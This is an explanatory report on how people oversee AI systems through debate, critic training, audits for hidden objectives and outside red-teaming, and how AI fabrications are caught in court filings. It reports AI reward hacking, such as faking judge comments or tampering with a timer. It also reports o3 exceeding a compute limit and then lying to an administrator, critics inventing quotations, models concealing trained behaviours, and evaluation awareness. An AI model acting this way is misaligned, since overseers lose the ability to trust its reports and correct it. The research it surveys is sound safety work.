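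Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, used laboratory trials to study cases where the decisive fact never comes out. They compared adversarial procedure, where the parties present the evidence, with inquisitorial procedure, where the judge leads the inquiry. Decision makers in the adversarial trials were more inclined to divide the amount at stake equally, which would benefit a party hiding a fact that would lose them the whole case.

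### Early experiments with AI debaters

The clearest early gains from AI debate came when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges answered more accurately after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. But the advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful passages.

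*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems, which the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate was little better than having the judge answer alone. It sometimes made the judge less accurate, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model.

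Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate. If researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time, a judge who trusts it will often be wrong, which makes debate look better by comparison.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both of these advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. A model called the proposer wrote an answer and argued for it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer, while consultancy had no critic. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

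The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The researchers knew the correct results, but the judges didn't.

A judge that approves everything can look accurate when most answers are right, so Elasky and colleagues used a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For each of the two groups, they calculated

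F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers that it rejected. The final score is the average of the F1 values for right and wrong answers. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, it is 70% accurate but scores only 0.41, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

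| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
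| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. The gains in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in the first row is also less certain than it looks, because it fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because a judge that approves a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

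Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can work through that case. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge alone. The judge also did less of its own checking when it had a critic, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

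The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because both held in three of the five pairs and neither held in the other two. The three successful pairs also used the most capable models, so some other ability might explain the difference.

Judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening objection did as well as those who also read the rebuttals, and in the successful pairs they reached the same verdict at least 94% of the time. These problems may have been short enough for the critic to point to the error straight away, whereas in theory debaters need many turns to narrow a long argument down to one disputed step. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same gain, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the gain from adding a critic.

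### What happened with 507 human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

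One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In another experiment, participants questioned a single consultant, which argued for either the true or the false statement. The other three experiments tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question, and whether it helped to discuss the debate with other people or with two AI models.

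| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after the AI arguments | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

In the second experiment, accuracy rose by 16 points after debate, the only statistically significant change in the table. But the participants who heard a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them were unsure and guessed again afterwards, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% without any help from the debate. The participants who heard a consultant started at 51.3%, so guessing again would not have raised their accuracy.

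Final answers were nine points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Still, accuracy rose in all four debate experiments, which makes it more likely that debate helped at least a little.

Combining people's answers helped more than letting them talk. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and counted their votes, the groups chose the true statement 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident participants raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Individually, 61.3% of people who had read a debate were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. A company could therefore accept confident verdicts and check the others more closely, although about one in four of the confident verdicts would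 still be wrong.

### When the judge was an AI model

Carro and colleagues also ran over 40 experiments with AI judges. Debate had little effect on the accuracy of most judges that answered without special instructions. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

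In other experiments, the researchers instructed the judge to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, the rate rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

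### How both studies can be right

The two studies gave AI judges different kinds of help, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer, so its opinion was useful whether it agreed or disagreed. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to defend the false statement, so the judge heard a skilled argument for it every time.

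The judges also differed in how much they could learn. Most of the AI judges in the second study chose the true statement at least about 85% of the time before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. The debaters could add little useful information but could still persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Gemini 3 Flash had more to learn from its critic, because it could solve only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the critic could solve 62.5%.

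A judge can check a criticism of a program or a puzzle by working through it, but can't check a claim about 1970s aviation policy that way. The human participants couldn't either, which may be why they were still wrong about 40% of the time.

An opponent therefore seems to help most when it tells the judge something new that the judge can check. It can point to the log to show that the coding agent never ran its tests, but it would probably help less with advice that no record can confirm.

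### How much stronger can the debaters be?

A critic has to know more than the judge, but the purpose of debate is to oversee systems that know far more than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as this gap grows. They had many pairs of models play four games, each with an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They then gave every model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the other system's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

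1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A system that is 400 points better at the game therefore wins 10 times out of 11. But a model's general ability may matter more in one role than in another. In most of the debate tests, judges with higher general ability chose the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In a game where models hid malicious behaviour in programs, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

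Engels and colleagues then calculated how well a model could oversee another whose general rating was 400 points higher. The overseer could work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 75% chance each succeed together only 56% of the time. With the best number of stages, the estimated success rates were:

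| Game | Success rate | What a random overseer would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% | Almost nothing |
| Finding malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | Almost nothing |
| Preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% | Almost nothing |

The judge in debate would do almost as well by flipping a coin, so having the highest success rate doesn't make debate the best method. The estimate for debate stays close to 50% for larger gaps.

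These figures extrapolate beyond the single stages that Engels and colleagues tested, and assume that each stage succeeds or fails independently. The debaters also had to follow a fixed format in which neither could agree with the other, so a different format might work better. But the figures suggest that a judge can't oversee a much stronger system just by listening to it debate an equally strong opponent.

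The human results don't quite fit this. People were probably further behind the debaters in ability than most of the AI judges were, yet they gained more from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly and people differ from AI models in more than ability.

### What critics learn when they train against a judge

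All of these experiments used models as their developers released them. Training could make an opponent more useful or better at fooling the judge, and it did both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes approved it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

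Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It wrote comments made to look like they came from the judge or a critic. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions included them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. With the critic, it then stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic made up 45% of the difference. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it wouldn't know when to stop training.

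In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The critic also stopped confirming correct solutions, even when instructed to, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution.

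The critic behaved worse in front of a weaker judge. When the judge had to answer in under 50 words, without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. The critic had learned to make false statements even though it was rewarded for exposing them. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Replies may therefore be more useful in training than in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where critics had not learned to bluff.

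Economic theory suggests a similar risk in human courts. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a trial in which one party tries to persuade the court that the other has withheld evidence. In their model, allowing this without suitable safeguards makes the court's decisions worse.

The obvious remedy is to reward the critic only when it convinces the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried this, using the correct answers to determine the reward, but the critic improved only slowly. It learned to recognise wrong solutions much faster than it learned to persuade the judge that they were wrong. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

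### Opponents that miss the same mistakes

Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and each critic misses 20% of them. If three critics make unrelated mistakes, only about one wrong answer gets past all of them. But if half of each critic's misses are shared by all three, about ten get past, and adding more critics of the same kind won't help.

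Elasky and colleagues used the same model for the critics and the proposer. When the critics erred, they usually approved wrong answers rather than inventing objections to right ones. Shared blind spots could explain this pattern, but so could a general tendency to agree.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges instead of critics. They gave some judges on each panel a true belief and others a false one, showed them a debate and let them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. Discussion favoured the truth in panels that mixed different models, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

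This supports using different models as judges, and perhaps as opponents too. But the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, which may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had planted the false beliefs, so the result is better evidence of how copies of a model spread an error than of how often they share one. When the judges were all copies of one model and voted without a discussion, seven were not significantly more accurate than three.

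Shared blind spots should matter less for deliberate lies than for honest mistakes. A copy of the lying model knows most of what the liar knows, so it will probably recognise the lie. But it may also share the liar's reasons for hiding the truth. Debate rewards the copy for exposing the lie, but that works only if training has taught it to prefer winning to cooperating with the liar.

### Was anyone lying?

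In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the wrong answers were mostly honest mistakes by a proposer that argued for its best attempt. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. That is encouraging, although a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be much harder to change than one instructed to deceive. Kenton and colleagues left this for later work.

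The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study came closer to lying, since one of them always defended a statement it probably had reason to think was false. But it did so because the researchers told it to, and the judge knew that one of the two statements had to be false.

In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the same group (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue less convincingly against their own beliefs. They asked four models 300 questions without an agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model answered reworded versions of the question consistently. The models then debated both sides in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

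Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But another model rated their arguments against their own beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. The judge may also have shared many of the debaters' beliefs, which would have made those beliefs easier to defend whether or not the debaters were sincere. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show that the judge was more likely to find the truth.

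Two other results suggest ways a liar could gain an advantage. Models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality over the one they believed. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

The experiments also contained a much higher proportion of false answers than an evaluator might meet in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are lies, and a judge with an opponent's help catches 80% of the lies but wrongly flags 5% of the honest reports as lies. The judge would catch 80 lies and wrongly flag 495 honest reports. Choosing between one true and one false statement doesn't test how often a judge would flag honest reports, because the judge never has to decide whether anyone is lying.

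A system that is much stronger than its judge might also know something that its opponent doesn't. In most of these experiments, both debaters saw the same problem and had the same abilities, so an opponent that looked for the flaw could usually find it. If a model is hiding what it did in an earlier session, an opponent without that session's log has no evidence to show the judge. To test whether opponents can expose deliberate deception, researchers need a model with a secret that is known to the researchers but not to the judge. Such a test would be closer to an audit for a hidden objective than to a debate over a mathematics problem.

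## Do red teams and outside auditors find hidden dishonesty?

Since 2025, researchers have run audits in which a team searches for a secret that someone has deliberately trained into a model. A red team's job is harder than a debate opponent's, because the team starts without a particular answer to attack. It has to think of situations in which the model might lie, create them, and recognise any lie the model tells. Someone appoints the team, which chooses its own tests and usually reports to the developer, who decides what to do about the results.

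Who does the searching also matters. An internal red team can study how the developer trained the model, but its employer may not welcome bad news. Outside contractors are more independent, though they rely on the developer for access. A rival developer has the expertise and gains when a competitor looks bad. Members of the public can sometimes earn a bounty for each fault they report, but they usually have only a customer's access.

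### Searching for a planted secret

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of the four teams that tried to identify the objective succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the objective can't repeat the search with a different tool.

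Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They trained copies of an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each behaviour in four different ways, making 56 models. The behaviours included inventing references about AI safety, and writing code that contained the expected answers to its own tests and presenting it as a complete solution. Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to keep it secret. Because these models could describe the behaviour before that training, their later concealment looks more like dishonesty than ignorance.

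The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most runs. It made ten guesses at the end, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
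| Many prompts that supply the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives. They also depend on a helper model to write their many prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than chat.

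Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had lighter training in concealment. When the training had explicitly penalised confessions, the tools did worse on average than chat alone. Inside access may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in another 2025 experiment, on sandbagging, testers who could only send inputs and read outputs couldn't identify the models that were underperforming on purpose.

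The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had also been trained not to confess. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the 56 models a real deceptive model would most resemble. Suppose one in ten new models hides something and an audit finds it 22% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is hiding something falls only from 10% to about 8%.

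These rates may understate what today's auditors can do, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger one would probably do better. But the test was lenient. Every model had a secret, so the investigator never had to recognize that a model was hiding nothing, and it was not penalized for nine wrong accusations if the tenth was right. Such narrow training may also leave clearer traces than a deception that develops gradually during ordinary training.

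### Why the investigator missed things

Often the investigator had the evidence but didn't understand it. When it examined a model that wrote its tests' answers into its code, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked whether the model was cheating on tests. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator decided that the model was flattering the user.

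Some tools also produced false leads. Shifting a model's activations towards honesty often made it confess to misconduct it hadn't been trained to commit, and the investigator spent its time following up these confessions. A human red team could make the same mistake if it trusted confessions too readily.

Repeating an audit with the same method may not help much. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 when it could supply the first words of many answers. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped the investigator find this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic,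 which revealed the behavior in almost every run.

A tool can be worth adding even if it performs poorly on average. Petri's transcripts lowered the overall success rate, but in 41 of 64 runs with them, the investigator noticed that a model was agreeing with users' mistakes, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. A developer would therefore probably learn more from two outside teams with different methods than from one team running its tests twice.

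### What outsiders found in o3

Outsiders have also found dishonesty that nobody planted. OpenAI gave several outside organisations early access to its o3 model before releasing it in April 2025, and summarised their findings in the safety report it published with the model (OpenAI, 2025).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had 15 days to test o3 and found reward hacking in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. In five of 24 experiments, it tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timer so that the program appeared to run implausibly fast.

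Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found cases closer to lying. It gave o3 a job that needed more than its allowance of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the model claimed to have stayed within 100 and made up another explanation for how it had finished the job. In another test, o3 promised, in return for administrator rights, not to use a certain tool, and then used it.

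OpenAI already knew that o3 made things up. In OpenAI's own test, which asked questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, about twice the 16% rate of the earlier o1. But some of those errors could be honest mistakes. In Apollo's test, the model had itself just changed the limit, so its own record contradicted what it told the administrator.

OpenAI might have found this without Apollo, since it had invited outsiders to look for deception and might otherwise have run similar tests itself. The findings didn't stop the release. OpenAI called the behaviour relatively harmless and said that users should know about it. Unlike a lost debate, a red team's findings change the model only if the developer acts on them.

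### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reports testing each model 100 times in each of 13 situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving and then lying about it. In one, OpenAI gave an agent an impossible programming assignment to see whether it would submit its work and falsely claim to have finished.

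On average, the two companies' models misbehaved about equally often. But OpenAI had developed nearly all of the situations by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, and a red team that adapted its attacks to Claude might have found more misbehavior. OpenAI also observed that o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, whereas Claude Opus 4 often deceived without using words associated with deception. A monitor that OpenAI developed on its own models' reasoning might therefore miss some of Claude's lies.

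Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, though three of the four were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI replied that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, and that it was already working on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It credited Anthropic with using some scenarios that OpenAI hadn't tried, including ones about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

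A company has a reason to say that it already knew about a problem. If each developer gave a third party a sealed list of its models' known faults before the exchange, outsiders could later count how many of the rival's findings were new. Without such a list, the 2025 exchange is better evidence that rivals can test each other's models than that they find problems the developer missed.

Rivals may also hold back criticism. The two companies had agreed to the exchange and published together, so each could expect a harsh report in return if it wrote one. A rival that needs permission to run tests can also lose that permission. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the companies had given each other temporary access with relaxed safety filters, and that Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's access after a dispute over terms of use.

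### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting ones had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories.

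Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than most auditors would have had to spend to do one properly, so some auditors probably invented readings without taking measurements, much like the coding agent that never ran its tests.

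The rules let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports, and barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

For the other half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

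False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Firms that audited factories under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also polluted less, especially the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties if an auditor told the truth.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. They estimate that an auditor who began taking real measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit and received 21,000 more. If nobody had been checking, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

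An AI company that picks its own testers can stop inviting those whose findings embarrass it, just as a factory could with its auditors. A regulator could copy the Gujarat reform by assigning the testers, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having someone else repeat a share of their tests. Tests are easier to repeat on a model than on a factory chimney, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the version the first team examined.

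But the Gujarat auditors knew what to measure and where. A red team can report every result accurately and still miss a lie because it never thought to test the situation in which the model lies. Repeating its tests wouldn't reveal the omission. The regulator could instead slip in a model with a planted secret, like the ones in *AuditBench*, and see whether the team finds it.

Surprise is also harder to arrange with a model than with a factory. In Gujarat, auditors announced their visits, which gave factories a chance to run their filters that day. The engineers who checked the auditors' readings came unannounced. But a model may recognise a test from its content. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned in 48% of samples about how its work would be graded, and in 14% it showed awareness that someone was testing its alignment. Apollo found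 no consistent link between this awareness and deception within individual test situations, but couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in real use.

### Access and bounties

Laws can require audits without requiring anyone to search for deception. Audits under laws such as the EU's AI Act mostly check whether a company follows set procedures. Bova and colleagues point out that only tests of the system itself, or studies of its effects on people, give direct evidence of how it behaves. These tests are expensive, and developers often decide for themselves whether to pay for them.

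A bounty could attract people whom no developer would think of hiring. It works best for faults that many customers could run into, such as a chatbot regularly inventing a refund policy. A well-hidden secret would require a much larger reward. Suppose a search costs $1,000 and succeeds 22% of the time, as with the hardest models in *AuditBench*. The bounty must then be at least about $4,500 to make the search worthwhile. If only one model in ten has a secret to find, the bounty must be about $45,000, and more if several people are competing for it.

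A regular fee avoids this problem. Bounty hunters might also lack the control over the model's input that the most effective tools in *AuditBench* required. A developer could give selected outsiders that control and promise not to punish them for breaking its usual terms of use. The promise wouldn't protect them much if the developer could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

### When checking is nobody's job

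Having AI agents criticise one another, as a developer might do to avoid all this, didn't reliably help in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a manager and eight coders all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and sending the other patients home at $500 each would average $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

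With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. None of these changes reliably closed the gap.

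In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any file. In most cases this brought the team back to about the level of a single agent.

The records of the teams' work suggest why. Agents in a team were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program on real data. When they discovered that it would miss sick patients, they were also less likely to fix it, and some explained the problem away or treated it as another agent's concern. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on this task. The explanation fits less well on a second task, a news recommender, where those differences consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

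All of the agents were Claude models, and their failures concerned safety and cost rather than lying. The reviewers also weren't rewarded for finding faults, so the study isn't evidence against the trained critics in debate. It still gives reason to doubt that a lie will be found just because several agents have looked at the work. A reviewer might approve a coding agent's report because it is clear and plausible, without opening the log to see whether the tests ran. One agent should have the job of comparing the report with the log, and the authority to hold the report back.

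The safety lead was an evaluator with nothing to gain from embarrassing the other agents, but its responsibilities were clear and it could act on what it found. People could make the same mistake as the AI teams. A developer might have an internal red team, two outside testers and a bounty programme, and still release a model that lies about its work because each group assumed another was checking for that.

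## Who has caught false AI output in real use?

Lawyers and people without lawyers now use language models to write court filings, and the models sometimes cite decisions that don't exist. The judge, acting as an evaluator, reads the filing before ruling on it. The opposing side, an adversary, also reads it and gains if it can show that a cited decision is invented.

Most of these citations are errors that filers passed on without looking them up, so they are better evidence about catching mistakes than about catching deliberate deception. Someone who wanted to deceive a court would probably choose a falsehood that is harder to check.

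### The scale of the problem

*AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but its data include Charlotin's, so the two counts aren't independent.

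People without lawyers filed about 60% of the US examples in the database from the first seven months of 2026, according to *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026). They also account for 64% of the entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the British barrister Matthew Lee (2026), though some of these are only suspected cases. The lawyers responsible for other cases mostly work alone or in small firms, which made up 90% of the firms in 114 US cases that Pfefferkorn examined in October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

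### What opponents found and what they missed

No one appears to have published a count of how many fabrications judges found and how many opposing lawyers found. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports only that opposing lawyers often find them and judges sometimes do. Peter Henderson, one of Liu's co-authors, gave a similar impression in Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. Individual cases do show how judges and opposing lawyers find fabrications.

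In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, the airline's lawyers couldn't find decisions that the passenger's lawyers had cited, at least six of which didn't exist. When the airline and the judge challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin records that the judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000 in 2023.

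After one false citation is discovered, an opponent may look for more, as happened in an Illinois case. Two families had won more than $32 million from the Chicago Housing Authority over lead paint in public housing. The authority's law firm then admitted that one of its motions cited a nonexistent case from ChatGPT. Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews As One Fake Case Turns Into Litany* (2025) reports that the families' lawyers checked the firm's other filings and found more false citations. In December 2025 the judge ordered the firm and one of its lawyers to pay $59,500 to the families' law firm, according to Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025).

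But opponents with a lot at stake have also missed obvious fakes. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, appeals judges preparing for a 2026 hearing noticed that a brief cited at least three cases that seemed to be fictitious and misrepresented the law in ten others, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Two sets of opposing lawyers had said nothing. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but focused on the issue that concerned the city.

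The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) explains why a sensible lawyer might not check every case an opponent cites. Many citations support minor points that nobody disputes. Software can check a whole brief, but someone still has to examine each citation it flags, rule out a typing error and write up the result, and the client pays for that time. The lawyer is trying to win the case, so a fake citation that doesn't affect the outcome may not be worth finding.

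Judges tend to find fakes when they look up a case to use it. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge discovered them after the hearing, while reading the main cases each side had cited. The opposing lawyer admitted he hadn't reviewed them. An Israeli judge had an easier task in *Vechtel v. Gershoni* because the filing quoted one of her own judgments, and she could see that the quotation wasn't in it.

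Sometimes neither the adversary nor the evaluator catches false AI output. Reason's *AI in Court* describes a California trial order that cited nonexistent cases. One side had introduced the cases, the other side's lawyer didn't notice they were fake, and the judge relied on them. An appeals court upheld the order anyway.

An adversary may also be no more careful than the person it is supposed to check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed fabricated citations. All four lawyers were removed from the case in June 2026, according to *AI Hallucinations in Court* by the legal software company Clio. A lawyer who hasn't checked their own brief has a reason not to accuse the other side, because the accusation may lead the judge to check both briefs.

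### What a fee award pays for

US courts increasingly make the filer pay the opponent's legal fees, but usually only if the opponent helped to expose the fakes. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, collects examples of both outcomes:

| Case | Did the opponent report the fakes? | Result |
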